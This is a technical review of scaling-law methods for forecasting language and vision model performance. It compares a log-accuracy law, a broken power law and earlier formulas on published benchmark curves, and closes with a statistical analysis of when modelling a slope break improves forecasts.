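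| Method | MRE on large runs, mean | MRE, standard deviation | MAE in points | RMSE on small runs, in points | R² on small runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-accuracy law | 1.96% | 1.20 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.986 |
| Broken law | 2.71% | 2.57 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.993 |
| Two-stage, linear | 6.67% | 6.96 | 4.4 | 2.3 | 0.943 |
| Two-stage, logistic | 6.35% | 3.28 | 4.7 | 1.7 | 0.974 |

RMSE is the root mean squared error of the fit, and R² is the share of the variation in scores that the curve reproduces, where 1 is a perfect fit. The broken law fits the small runs better than the log-accuracy law on both measures, but its forecasts are worse on average. This is what one would expect if its extra constants partly fitted noise.

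But the evidence for that explanation is weak, because the average again depends on ARC-Easy. The broken law had the lower error on three of the five benchmarks. Without ARC-Easy, its average MRE, calculated from the first table, is 1.64%, against 1.86% for the log-accuracy law. Its MRE is also slightly lower on the seven benchmarks missing from the second table, at 6.57% against 6.68%. A closer fit to the small runs therefore did not reliably predict either a lower average error or a worse forecast.

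The other two rows of the table are for two-stage methods, which first predict a loss from training compute and then predict accuracy from that loss. The team used negative log-likelihood as the loss, a measure of how little probability the model gives to the right text, and tried a straight line and a logistic curve for the second step. Both methods missed by more than 4 points on average, at least twice as much as either direct law. Krajewski and colleagues attribute this to compounding, since the second step inherits and can amplify any error from the first. They add that two-stage models often fit the small runs better but extrapolate worse, citing ARC-Challenge as an example. On average, however, both two-stage methods fit the small runs less closely than the direct laws did. The choice of loss is unlikely to explain the result, because nearly all the losses they examined tracked accuracy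 closely, with R² mostly above 0.95. The two-stage approach is still common, and *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) calls it the traditional one.

### Moving the cut-off

A result from one cut-off might be due to luck, so the team repeated the test with cut-offs from 6 × 10¹⁹ to 5 × 10²² FLOPs. It counted a forecast as a success if its MRE was below 10%. For each benchmark and method, it then fitted a logistic regression, a curve giving the probability of success at each cut-off, and used it to estimate the cut-off at which a forecast becomes more likely to succeed than to fail.

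The log-accuracy law was the most resilient method, with the broken law close behind. The two-stage methods needed much higher cut-offs before they became reliable. On many benchmarks the log-accuracy law's error also changed more smoothly as the cut-off moved, although Krajewski and colleagues note cases in which the broken law extrapolated better. The sweep supports the impression from the main table that the simple law is steadier, but it is weaker evidence about why.

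One reason is that moving the cut-off simultaneously changes the amount of data in the fit, the distance of the forecast and the set of models used to test it. The table shows these changes for models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. The counts come from the experiment list, and the lower limit stays at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs.

| Cut-off (FLOPs) | Runs available for the fit | Held-out runs | Largest extrapolation ratio |
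|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10¹⁹ | 16 | 34 | 665 |
| 6 × 10²⁰ | 28 | 22 | 65 |
| 6 × 10²¹ | 40 | 10 | 6.5 |
| 2 × 10²² | 44 | 6 | 3.2 |

If a law fails at the lowest cut-off, we can't tell whether it had too few runs to fit or had to extrapolate too far. One could separate these causes by keeping the held-out models fixed while removing some of the small runs, or by keeping the number of small runs fixed while shifting them to lower budgets. At the upper end of the sweep, a cut-off of 5 × 10²² FLOPs leaves no models to test, because the largest took 3.77 × 10²² FLOPs.

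The 10% criterion is also stricter on some benchmarks than on others. On SciQ, where the large models score above 90%, a forecast can miss by nine points and still pass. SciQ accuracy rises only from about 93% to 95% between the top of the main fitting range and the largest model, so even a forecast of no change would pass. On LBPP, where accuracy is around 11%, a forecast fails if it misses by little more than one point.

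At the main cut-off, the log-accuracy law passes on eleven benchmarks and the broken law on ten. The log-accuracy law passes on GSM8K at 9.67%, and the broken law fails on TriviaQA at 10.13%, so a cut-off of 9% or 11% would have changed the tally.

### Differences in how the two laws were treated

For multiple-choice tests, the log-accuracy law included the guessing level as a known number, while the shape of the broken law's curve near that level had to be estimated from the runs. This is partly a real advantage of the simple law, since any developer can find out a test's guessing level. But a developer could also build that level into a broken law, and the comparison does not show how well such a version would do.

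The team also selected the small runs differently for the two laws. For the log-accuracy law, it kept only runs that scored at least 5 percentage points above guessing, because lower scores were noisy and disturbed the fit. It lowered this threshold to 2 points for LBPP, because all the models scored poorly on it and a stricter rule would have left too few runs. For the broken law, it kept every run that scored above guessing.

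The log-accuracy curves fitted to all the data give an estimate of how many of the 40 small runs the 5-point rule removed on each benchmark. It removed practically none on ARC-Easy, SciQ, PIQA and LAMBADA, about four on HellaSwag, about 13 each on TriviaQA and HumanEval, about 15 each on ARC-Challenge and WebQS, about half on Winogrande, and about 24 on GSM8K. The two laws were therefore fitted to nearly the same data on some benchmarks and to very different data on others.

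The log-accuracy law won on only one of the five benchmarks where the selection removed few or no runs, but on five of the other seven, counting LBPP. With twelve benchmarks, this split could easily be random. It would also occur if near-chance runs were distorting the broken law's fit. For instance, the law's single break might fit the slow start of the curve, leaving only the constant a to fit the slowdown near the top.

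Krajewski and colleagues, however, write that they used the looser rule because the additional runs helped the broken law to estimate its lower end and improved its extrapolation. If so, the difference in selection made the comparison more favourable to the broken law. Results for each benchmark would be useful, because an average improvement could hide harm on GSM8K or Winogrande. And if they judged the improvement on the models above the cut-off, those models were no longer fully held out for the broken law.

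The log-accuracy law raises a similar concern, because the team chose its formula after noticing in preliminary exploration that log accuracy and compute formed a nearly straight line on a log-log plot. Any large models included in that exploration would have influenced the choice of formula, even though the final fit excluded them. The broken law's formula dates from 2022, so it could not have been adapted to these runs.

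The selection rule also causes a problem for the cut-off sweep. On the same fitted curves, GSM8K scores reach 5% only at about 2.7 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. With a cut-off of 6 × 10¹⁹, the rule would leave no runs for the log-accuracy law on GSM8K or Winogrande, and only about three on TriviaQA and HumanEval. A developer at that scale would have to wait for larger models or use scores that the team considers too noisy. The law can therefore hold up at low cut-offs only on benchmarks where small models already score well above guessing. Krajewski and colleagues state a version of this limit, writing that extrapolation is reliable only above a compute level specific to each task.

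### Adding a ceiling and changing the fit

The version of the log-accuracy law with a fitted accuracy ceiling has the lowest errors in the study. Its average MRE over the twelve benchmarks, calculated from the appendix table, is 3.17%, and its average MAE is 1.5 points.

It beats the broken law on ten of the twelve benchmarks, all except SciQ and LAMBADA. The average difference in MRE is 1.8 percentage points with a standard error of about 0.6, so this lead is much less likely to be an accident of the choice of benchmarks than the lead of the two-constant version. On five benchmarks, the fit put the ceiling below 100%:

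| Benchmark | Fitted ceiling | MRE without ceiling | MRE with ceiling | MRE, broken law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 0.903 | 1.86% | 0.30% | 1.06% |
| HellaSwag | 0.912 | 3.74% | 0.99% | 2.15% |
| LAMBADA | 0.947 | 3.45% | 2.27% | 0.58% |
| Winogrande | 0.776 | 1.64% | 1.65% | 4.93% |
| WebQS | 0.510 | 7.28% | 1.26% | 1.46% |

The first three rows suggest that the two-constant law's forecasts were too high because it assumes that accuracy keeps rising toward 100%. The broken law can level off earlier, which may be why it did better on all three in the main comparison. WebQS is harder to explain, because its ceiling of 51% is implausible but still cut the error from 7.28% to 1.26%. A wrong ceiling can still produce the right curvature over a factor of 6.5 in compute, but it would eventually make the forecast too low over a longer range.

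On the remaining seven benchmarks, the fitted ceiling was 1.000, which reduces the formula to the original two-constant law, but the errors still changed. The MRE fell from 13.43% to 6.17% on LBPP and rose from 9.67% to 10.99% on GSM8K. The average MRE over all seven fell from about 5.5% to 4.5%.

Since the formula was the same, these changes must come from how the team fitted it. The team had used ordinary least squares for the two-constant law and switched to a method less sensitive to outliers for the version with a ceiling. It may also have selected the runs differently. The effect is about one percentage point, four times the gap between the log-accuracy law and the broken law in the main table. On LBPP, the refitted simple law's error is slightly lower than the broken law's 6.70%, reversing their order.

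This makes it hard to attribute the small gap in the main table to the number of constants. It also weakens the appendix result, since a different fit might have improved the broken law's forecasts too. In addition, the team had already seen the large models' scores when it reported the version with a ceiling. Still, a single constant with a clear meaning improved the forecasts on four of the five benchmarks where it took effect and left the fifth almost unchanged.

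### Other forecasts from the same models

Krajewski and colleagues also applied the log-accuracy approach to forecasts for which they did not fit a broken law. The most favorable case was the average score on the ten benchmarks in the main comparison other than GSM8K and LBPP. Fitted to models below the usual cut-off, the two-constant law predicted this average for the larger models with an MRE of 2.08% and an MAE of 1.2 points. When the same ten benchmarks are predicted individually, its MRE averages about 3.3%. Some of the error on individual benchmarks evidently cancels out in the average, which helps a developer forecast general ability but not a specific skill such as writing code.

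Extrapolation was harder when the number of tokens per parameter varied. To account for this variation, the team replaced the single compute term with one term for model size and another for the amount of data. They held out all models above 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs and all models trained at the highest ratio, 160 tokens per parameter. The MRE on the held-out models was 6.42%, although the MAE was 1.8 points, slightly lower than in the main comparison.

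The models trained on C4 provide a check on whether the log-accuracy law suits only one data mixture. They cover 44 budgets from 10¹⁸ to 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs, and on eight benchmarks their accuracy rose more than 10 points above guessing. The law fitted these scores well, but the team fitted it to all the C4 runs and did not forecast larger ones. The result therefore supports the shape of the law on different data but does not compare its forecasts with those of the broken law.

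### Later work

Krajewski and colleagues presented the study at ICLR 2026. Later papers have taken up the idea of predicting accuracy directly from compute, but they have mostly compared it with different methods or used different curves from those in the study.

*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026), the closest successor to the broken law, extends it to several inputs at once, such as model size, the amount of data and the number of training steps. It reports considerably more accurate extrapolation than with earlier formulas. Its main comparison includes two earlier formulas and three reduced versions of the new one, but not the log-accuracy law, so the result does not change the findings of the Apple comparison.

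*Universal scaling law* covers several of the same benchmarks, including ARC, HellaSwag, PIQA, SciQ and LAMBADA, and also uses 20 tokens per parameter. Its models are mixtures of experts, which the Apple team had not tested. Its near-logistic curve adds support for simple S-shaped curves on another architecture but does not replicate the log-accuracy formula. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* cites the Apple law, but the direct curve in its own comparison is a logistic fitted to the number of training steps.

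*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) lists the broken law and the Apple study among earlier attempts to predict benchmark scores and concludes that doing so reliably is still a challenge. It gives its own predictor more information than compute or loss alone. The Apple study is open to this criticism because it reports average errors without prediction intervals, so a developer cannot tell from a fitted curve whether the next forecast is likely to be off by half a point or by five. The Apple team has released its evaluation results and fitting code, so others could refit both laws with the same runs, guessing level and fitting method.

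## Refits of published scaling curves

Unlike the Apple team, which trained its own models, Caballero and colleagues worked mostly with curves that others had already measured, so they could test the broken law on many more curves. The broken law forecast far better than the error-rate power laws M1 and M2, which is the strongest evidence for allowing breaks.

### A benchmark for extrapolation

Their main data come from a collection that Ibrahim Alabdulmohsin and two colleagues at Google released with *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*. It has 92 curves in four groups:

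| Group | Curves | Models | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 72 | Six networks | Error rate on four sets of pictures |
| Translation | 5 | Five designs | Loss |
| Language modelling | 5 | 17 million to 1.07 billion parameters | Loss |
| BIG-Bench language tasks | 10 | One model with 262 million parameters | Error rate on five tasks |

The six image networks are small and large versions of three designs: residual networks (BiT), vision transformers (ViT) and MLP mixers (MiX). The Google team trained them on a private collection of 300 million labelled pictures. It then gave each network 5, 10 or 25 labelled examples per category from each of four new datasets and measured its error on that dataset, which produced 72 curves. For BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tests, the team picked the five tasks on which training helped most.

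The horizontal axis is the amount of training data. The team fitted each formula to the lower half of the range and tested it on the upper half, so no forecast goes beyond twice the largest amount in the fit. The translation curves have so few points that the team tested the formulas on only one, at 512 million sentence pairs.

To show why extrapolation should be the test, the Google researchers took a vision transformer whose ImageNet error looked like a straight line on a log-log plot. They fitted five versions of M2 to that error, with exponents from about 0.24 to 0.40 and the other constants adjusted to match. The five curves nearly coincided on the points used for fitting, which went up to 500 million examples. An exponent of 0.24 fit those points best, but 0.40 best predicted the error between one and two billion examples.

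The team also proposed M4, which starts as a weighted average of two error rates, the guessing level y₀ and the eventual limit a:

y = (w y₀ + a) / (1 + w)

When the weight w is large, the error stays near y₀, and as w shrinks the error approaches a. Setting w = b x^(−c), where x is the number of training examples, makes the final approach a power law. Rearranging gives

(y − a) / (y₀ − y) = b x^(−c)

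which is a logistic curve in log x. The last step adds an exponent m, so that the formula covers M2 as well:

(y − a) / (y₀ − y)^m = b x^(−c)

The formula reduces to M2 when m = 0, because the denominator is then 1, and to the logistic curve when m = 1. The team fixed y₀ at the guessing level and fitted the other four constants.

The first test of M4 used an artificial problem with a known answer. A simple classifier learned from data in which a random 20% of the labels were wrong, so its error could not fall below 20%. M2 recovered the right curve only when the small training sets, on which the classifier was still close to guessing, were discarded. M4 recovered it with or without them. On the image curves, M4 gave better forecasts than M1, M2 and M3 more than 70% of the time.

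### The broken law on the same curves

Caballero and colleagues (ICLR 2023) added the broken law to the same comparison. The table gives the share of curves on which each formula had the lowest RMSLE, with the number of curves in brackets.

| Formula | 72 image curves | 20 language curves |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | 2.78% (2) | 10% (2) |
| M2 | 4.17% (3) | 5% (1) |
| M3 | 9.72% (7) | 10% (2) |
| M4 | 13.89% (10) | 0% (0) |
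| Broken law | 69.44% (50) | 75% (15) |

When the published errors are compared two laws at a time instead of all five at once, the broken law has a lower error than M1 on 67 of the 72 image curves, M2 on 63 and M4 on 55. On the 20 language curves, it beats M1 on 17 and M2 on 16.

The individual results vary a great deal:

| Curve | M1 | M2 | M4 | Broken law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 10 examples, large BiT | 0.127 | 0.127 | 0.031 | 0.007 |
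| Birds 200, 25 examples, small MiX | 0.140 | 0.140 | 0.021 | 0.016 |
| CIFAR-100, 10 examples, small ViT | 0.068 | 0.021 | 0.025 | 0.026 |
| Caltech101, 5 examples, small MiX | 0.243 | 0.243 | 0.073 | 0.019 |
| Caltech101, 25 examples, small MiX | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.165 | 0.193 |
| Caltech101, 10 examples, large MiX | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.130 | 0.213 |
| Translation, 6 encoder and 6 decoder layers | 0.262 | 0.038 | 0.021 | 0.001 |
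| BIG-Bench unit conversion, 1 example | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.011 |

An RMSLE of 0.193 means that predictions typically miss by about a fifth of the error rate. That result came from the small mixer on Caltech101, a set of pictures of everyday objects, with 25 examples per category. With 5 examples per category, the broken law's prediction error for the same network and dataset was less than a tenth of M1's, one of its best results relative to M1.

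M1 beats the broken law on five image curves, all from mixers on Caltech101. Caballero and colleagues suggest that their forecasts were poor there and on BIG-Bench because the largest run in the fit was close to a break or still short of it, and because there were too few points for the software to distinguish a break from noise. They judged this by eye with the held-out points in view, so a developer who had only the smaller runs would not have had this warning.

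### A second team's fits

In *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared their own method with the same five formulas on the same curves. On the image curves, their average errors for M1 to M4 agree with the averages of Caballero's published rows, but their errors for the broken law are larger. The fifth column of the table is calculated from Caballero's rows, and the last column shows Lee's results.

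| Dataset | M1 | M2 | M4 | Broken law, Caballero | Broken law, Lee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.084 | 0.083 | 0.016 | 0.006 | 0.012 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.080 | 0.063 | 0.031 | 0.028 | 0.035 |
| Birds 200 | 0.075 | 0.073 | 0.030 | 0.016 | 0.024 |
| Caltech101 | 0.179 | 0.111 | 0.089 | 0.077 | 0.091 |
| **All 72 curves** | **0.105** | **0.082** | **0.042** | **0.032** | **0.041** |

At an error rate of 40%, an RMSLE of 0.105 is a miss of about 4 percentage points, and an RMSLE of 0.032 or 0.041 is a miss of 1.3 to 1.6 points. So the lead over M1 and M2 on images remains when a different fitter is used, but the lead over M4 nearly disappears.

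The change is larger on the ten BIG-Bench curves, where the broken law goes from the best of the five formulas to the worst. Its average error is 0.007 in Caballero's table and 0.016 in Lee's. Both tables use the same formula and data, so the gap must come from the fitting, which includes the choice of how many breaks to allow. A broken law can be fitted badly in more ways than M1 can.

Lee and colleagues also tested the formulas on data outside the Google collection. On 192 curves from the training of language models, the broken law was again the worst of the five, with an average RMSLE of 0.100, against 0.073 for M1 and 0.041 for M4. It was the best on 16 curves with double descent, in which error falls, rises for a while and then falls again. Its RMSLE on these was 0.047, against 0.114 for both M1 and M2 and 0.091 for M4. Extra segments should matter most on such curves, because none of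 the other four formulas can change direction. However, Lee and colleagues point out that a broken law fitted while the error is still rising will predict that it keeps rising forever.

### Training data and training compute

Switching from data to compute has little effect on forecasts for the image curves. Their horizontal axis shows the number of examples a network has seen, including repeats, and a given network needs about the same compute for each one, so compute is roughly proportional to the number of examples. Multiplying the horizontal axis by a constant changes the fitted values of b and the positions of the breaks, but not the forecasts.

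In each image curve, compute grows because one network trains on more data, whereas in Apple's main comparison the model and the data grow together. A network of fixed size eventually learns about as much as it can, and its error levels off even if a larger network would still be improving. The benchmark therefore contains bends that a developer who scales both together might never see.

Caballero and colleagues report two comparisons that are closer to the developer's problem. They took ImageNet results for vision transformers from an earlier Google study and kept the best result across model sizes at each compute budget. They compared the broken scaling law with M3, which the earlier study had used.

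| ImageNet test | M3 | Broken law |
|---|---|---|
| 10 labelled examples per category | 0.0147 ± 0.0066 | 0.0088 ± 0.0051 |
| After further training on ImageNet | 0.0057 ± 0.0034 | 0.0054 ± 0.0035 |

The ranges, which reflect how much the squared errors vary among the held-out points, overlap in both rows. In the second row, the errors differ by less than a tenth of either range. Errors this close are weak support for broken laws, and the comparison did not include M1 or M2. The paper plots several more quantities against compute, including the quality of image and video generators and the strength of a Connect Four player, but does not give the errors of any rival formula for them.

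The boldest claim is Caballero and colleagues' extrapolation to GPT-4 over a factor of more than 100,000 in compute, with GPT-4 as the only held-out point. They read the data off a chart in OpenAI's report and do not state how many smaller runs they fitted. The vertical axis is bits per word on OpenAI's internal code, which measures how well the model predicts the next piece of text. This is a loss, not a benchmark score, although they call it downstream performance.

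OpenAI's own forecast of the same quantity was also accurate, and it used M2, fitted to runs with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The case shows that a broken law can extrapolate a smooth loss curve a very long way, but it gives no reason to prefer a broken law to a simple power law.

### How fair was the contest?

Each plot from Caballero and colleagues shows the region around a single break unless they state otherwise, so the plots cannot be used to estimate how often a developer will encounter a break.

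Selection bias matters more for the dozens of extra plots in the appendices than for the two main tables. The Google team assembled its 92 curves to promote a different formula, before the broken law was published, so it can hardly have selected them to favor breaks.

Some of the extra plots are also weak because they have too few points. For several language tasks, Caballero and colleagues used GPT-3's published scores at eight model sizes, fitting seven and holding out the largest. A broken law with one break has six constants, so seven points leave almost nothing to check the fit against. They say they included tasks on which seven points were enough, and that many others would need considerably more. Another plot, of reading-comprehension scores against input length, has four points. At least one is held out, which leaves at most three to fit six constants, too few to determine them.

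The Google team supplied the numbers for M1 to M4 by correspondence, so different people fitted the rivals and the broken law, with different software. Even so, the rivals' weakness seems to lie mostly in their formulas rather than in careless fitting. M1 and M2 have identical errors on 57 of the 72 image curves, which means that M2's limit came out at zero and its third constant had no effect. The same pattern would appear if the fitting program never moved the limit from its starting value. But Lee and colleagues also fitted both formulas with a Bayesian sampling method, which averages over many plausible sets of constants, and on ImageNet M2 was again barely better than M1, at 0.0789 against 0.0794.

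There is stronger evidence that Caballero's comparison understates M4's accuracy. *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* reports lower errors for M4 than Caballero does on several language curves. Using those figures would reduce the broken law's wins from 15 of the 20 language curves to 12.

The curves are also not all independent, because six networks produced all 72 image curves and one language model produced all ten BIG-Bench curves. If one network's training happened to produce a bend that the broken law fits well, that bend could appear in twelve curves.

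The comparison did not include the log-accuracy law, which Krajewski and colleagues proposed three years later. No one has yet reported its errors on these curves.

### Caballero's position on S-curves

Caballero and colleagues think it relatively likely that some variant of a broken power law is the "true" form of many, perhaps all, neural-network scaling curves. They also concede that a small number of runs may not be enough to fit one accurately. Since runs cost money, they expect large companies to make better forecasts than universities.

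In *All of Ethan Caballero's Comments + Replies*, a page of Alignment Forum posts, Caballero states that sigmoids, or S-shaped curves, do not extrapolate neural network performance accurately, and advises using a broken law instead. When readers ask how to fit one or how anyone could foresee the next break, Caballero points them to the paper's fitting instructions and its section on the limits of prediction. According to these replies, a very large number of training runs can make a gradual break foreseeable, but not a sharp one.

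Caballero's conclusion about S-curves is more general than the evidence supports. M4, which is an S-curve, came within 0.001 of the broken law on Lee's average over the image curves and did far better on the 192 language-model curves. The log-accuracy law, also an S-curve, extrapolated about as well as the broken law in the Apple study. Caballero's conclusion is easier to defend for dense, smooth curves such as those on ImageNet, where the broken law had less error than M4 in both teams' fits.

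Lukas Finnveden, another forum member, asked in reply whether the method amounts to finding the last straight segment on a log-log plot and extending it. Finnveden worried that benchmark data are too noisy for this, and noted that under this advice, how fast models improve on random guessing would not help predict how fast they approach a perfect score.

The log-accuracy law uses the same constants, A and α, for the whole curve, so runs in the lower part help to estimate the upper part. A broken law can give the two parts unrelated slopes, so the second slope has to be estimated from runs that have already begun to show it.

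### Why the 2022 and 2025 results are compatible

In 2022, Caballero and colleagues showed that a broken law usually beats M1 and M2. Krajewski and colleagues compared the broken law with an S-shaped law. The two results are compatible. It is still unclear whether the broken law did better in 2022 because it has breaks or because M1 and M2 cannot fit a curve that starts flat at chance-level error.

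M4 helps answer this because it has a built-in guessing level and no breaks. On the image curves, replacing M2 with M4 lowers the average RMSLE from 0.082 to 0.042. This is about 80% of the improvement over M2 that Caballero's broken law achieves, and about 98% of Lee's. A curve with a single, standard bend therefore achieves most of the gain over M2.

M4 also comes very close to containing the log-accuracy law. Suppose the limit a is zero and write Q for chance-normalised accuracy. The error y is then proportional to 1 − Q, the gap y₀ − y is proportional to Q, and M4 becomes

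(1 − Q) / Q^m = B x^(−c)

where B is a new constant. Now set m = ½ and write u for −log Q, as before. The left side equals

Q^(−1/2) − Q^(1/2) = e^(u/2) − e^(−u/2) = u + u³/24 + …

and the first term alone gives u = B x^(−c), which is the log-accuracy law. The two left sides differ by 2% when Q is 0.5 and by 6% when Q is 0.3. They separate near the guessing level, with a gap of 24% at Q = 0.1, but the Apple team left most such runs out of its fits anyway.

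The 2022 benchmark included a close relative of the Apple law, M4, which was the strongest alternative to the broken law on the image curves. This is indirect evidence, because M4 fits both m and the limit a to the data, and the best values may have been far from ½ and zero. The limit in particular could matter a lot, because the two-constant log-accuracy law assumes that accuracy approaches 100%, which is a poor assumption for a small network of fixed size. On this benchmark, that law would probably have needed the extra constant for a ceiling, which improved several of the Apple forecasts.

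The short forecasts also favored the broken law in 2022, because an error in the final slope causes a larger forecast error as the extrapolation ratio grows. A slope error of 0.05 makes the forecast wrong by 3.5% at a ratio of 2, the limit for the Google benchmark, and by about 10% at 6.7, the largest ratio the Apple team reports. A flexible curve with a poorly determined final slope can therefore do well in the shorter test and badly in the longer one.

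Noise probably contributes as well. In Caballero's fits, the broken law has 63% less error than M4 on ImageNet but only 13% less on Caltech101. On BIG-Bench, where the Google team describes the curves as quite noisy, two teams fitting the same formula got average errors that differ by a factor of 2.4. The Apple fits resemble these harder cases because each uses at most 40 runs, and some of the benchmarks have only a few hundred questions. Under those conditions, a formula with the right bend built in has an advantage over one whose bend must be estimated from the data. The broken law has the advantage if the built-in bend is wrong, as it would be for double descent.

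Both sets of measurements are public, so someone could run the missing comparisons. Fitting M4 to the Apple runs would be especially informative, because M4 has a known guessing level and an adjustable ceiling but no break. If M4 matched the log-accuracy law and beat the broken law on those runs, the S-shape would account for most of the broken law's gains in 2022. If the broken law beat M4, the extra constants that breaks require would be justified on the kind of curve developers need to extrapolate.

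## Error analysis and simulation: when extra parameters help

A forecast can miss because the chosen curve has the wrong shape, or because noise in the small runs has shifted the curve's constants. Statisticians call the error from a wrong shape bias and the error from noise variance. Suppose a developer could repeat the whole series of small runs many times, with new random starting weights each time, and refit the same formula. The forecasts would scatter around their own average. The variance measures that scatter, and the bias is the gap between the average forecast and the truth:

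E[(ŷ − y)²] = (E[ŷ] − y)² + Var(ŷ)

Here ŷ is the forecast, y is the true value for the large model, and E is an average over the repetitions. The large model's measured score contains its own noise, which adds to the error regardless of which curve the developer uses.

Extra constants usually reduce bias and increase variance. If a two-constant law cannot match the shape of the curve, its forecasts will be nearly the same across repeated series of runs, but consistently wrong. A six-constant law may be right on average, yet its forecast may still be far off in the one series of runs the developer can afford.

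### How noise grows beyond the data

The error-rate power law M1 is the easiest case because it is a straight line on a log-log plot. Let x be the base-10 logarithm of compute, so one unit of x is a decade, or a tenfold range. Suppose the natural logarithm of the error rate scatters around the true line with standard deviation σ, which is one noise unit. If σ is 0.03, runs typically land about 3% above or below the line.

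The fitted line passes through the average of the n runs, at x̄, and its forecast at x* is that average plus the fitted slope times the distance x* − x̄. The average has a standard error of σ/√n. The slope has a standard error of σ/√S, where S is the sum of the squared distances of the runs from x̄. These two errors are independent, so their squares add:

SE = σ √[1/n + (x* − x̄)²/S]

If the runs are spread evenly over L decades, S is close to nL²/12. A forecast at r times the largest compute lies L/2 + log₁₀ r from the middle of the data, which gives

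SE = (σ/√n) √[1 + 12(½ + log₁₀ r / L)²]

The main Apple fit has about 40 runs between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs, a range of 3.3 decades. At 6.7 times the largest budget, the square-root term is 2.79. Dividing it by √n, which is 6.32, gives a standard error of about 0.44 times the noise in a single training run, even though the forecast lies outside the data.

Suppose the slope changed late in the range and only the last nine runs, covering 0.75 decades, follow the new slope. A line fitted to those nine runs has a standard error of about 1.9 noise units at the same target, more than four times as large as before, mainly because they span less than a quarter of the original range. The developer would need about 160 runs in those 0.75 decades to bring the standard error back to 0.44.

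A broken law with a late break is in a similar position because its forecast depends on the slope of its last segment. It does somewhat better than a separate line through nine runs because its segments have to join, but fitting it also requires estimating the break's location and width.

### What a missed break costs

The opposite risk is that the fitted curve leaves out a break. If the slope changes by Δ exactly at the cut-off, no run in the fit shows the change, and the forecast is off by a factor of r^Δ at r times the cut-off compute. For a change of 0.1, the forecast is off by 21% at 6.7 times the cut-off compute and by 58% at 100 times.

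The earlier worked forecast used an exponent of 0.137 and predicted an error rate of 23.1% at 6.67 times the compute of the second run. If the exponent dropped to 0.037 after that run, the true error rate would be 27.9%, and the forecast would overstate accuracy by almost five percentage points.

The table compares this error with the error from noise, taking σ as 3%.

| Compute, relative to the largest run in the fit | Standard error, line through 40 runs | Standard error, line through last 9 runs | Error from an unseen slope change of 0.1 |
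|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.1% | 3.3% | 7% |
| 6.7 times | 1.3% | 5.6% | 21% |
| 100 times | 1.9% | 11% | 58% |
| 1,000 times | 2.4% | 16% | 100% |

The 40-run line's standard error is very small throughout, but it assumes that the true curve stays straight. The second column therefore does not measure the risk shown in the last column.

A missed break can cause a larger forecast error when it lies inside the data than when it lies at the cut-off. Suppose the slope changes by 0.1 at 0.75 decades below the cut-off and the developer fits one line to all 40 runs. The line tilts slightly towards the new slope, but the 31 earlier runs keep it close to the old one. At 6.7 times the compute, the forecast is off by about 31%, compared with 21% for a break at the cut-off, because the true curve has followed the new slope over a wider range of compute. But the developer has some warning in this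 case. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends inspecting the residuals, the gaps between the runs and the fitted curve, since a systematic pattern in them may mean that the formula does not capture a change of regime.

### When modelling a break pays

How large does a slope change have to be before it is worth modelling? Take the most favourable case for the broken law, in which the developer already knows where the break is and that it is sharp. Only one extra constant, the slope change Δ, remains to be estimated. Let V be the variance of the forecast from a single straight line, and let s be the standard error of the estimated slope change. The expected squared errors are then

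without the break: V + k²Δ²

with the break: V + k²s²

The factor k grows with the length of the extrapolation, but it is the same in both lines. So however far ahead the developer is forecasting, modelling the break improves the forecast only if the true change is larger than the standard error of its estimate.

Economists have studied the same trade-off in time series whose behaviour changes at some date. Boot and Pick (2019), in *Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?*, compare a biased forecast from the full series with a noisier one from only the data after the break. They show that the full-series forecast is at least as accurate if its squared bias is no larger than the extra variance of the post-break forecast.

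For evenly spread runs, the least-squares standard error of the slope change is

s = √3 σ / (√n · ln R · [t(1 − t)]^(3/2))

where R is the ratio of the largest to the smallest compute in the fit and t is the share of the range, in decades, that lies above the break. The last factor makes breaks near either end of the data very hard to measure.

To calculate the thresholds, the developer needs a noise level. The small runs lay an average of 0.7 percentage points from the broken law on the five multiple-choice benchmarks for which Krajewski and colleagues report their scatter. Fitting six constants to 40 runs absorbs some of the noise, so the true figure is nearer 0.8 points, or about 3% of an error rate of 27%. With σ = 0.03, 40 runs and a range of 3.3 decades, the thresholds are as follows.

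| Position of the break | Runs above it | Smallest slope change worth modelling | Standard error at 6.7 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the range | 20 | 0.009 | 2.1% |
| 0.75 decades below the cut-off | 9 | 0.015 | 4.2% |
| A factor of 2 below the cut-off | about 4 | 0.046 | 11% |

These thresholds are low. With an exponent of about 0.14, a change of 0.02, or a seventh of the slope, is worth modelling if the break is known and lies 0.75 decades below the cut-off. Doubling the noise doubles every threshold, and quadrupling the number of runs halves them. Omitting a real break can also do much more harm than including an unnecessary one. In the middle row, an unnecessary break raises the standard error from 1.3% to 4.2%, whereas leaving out a real slope change of 0.1 produces an error of 31%. If noise were the only difficulty and the break were known, developers should allow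 for breaks quite freely.

In practice the developer sees only an estimate of the slope change, which may be large by chance. An ordinary test for any break, at the 5% level, requires the squared ratio of the estimate to its standard error to exceed 3.84. Boot and Pick instead test whether the break is large enough to improve the forecast, which raises the threshold to 7.00. In the middle row of the table, the estimated change would have to be about 0.039 to pass their test, compared with 0.029 for the ordinary test.

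The developer usually also has to estimate where the break is. When they search for the best-fitting position, a run of unlucky scores can look like a break. Boot and Pick show that uncertainty about the break's date makes the post-break forecast worse, so a break must be larger before modelling it improves the forecast. In a large collection of American macroeconomic series, they find two to three times fewer breaks that matter for forecasting than a standard test indicates. A plain-language account of the work, *Do structural breaks matter when forecasting?* (2017), describes a break worth modelling as "very large".

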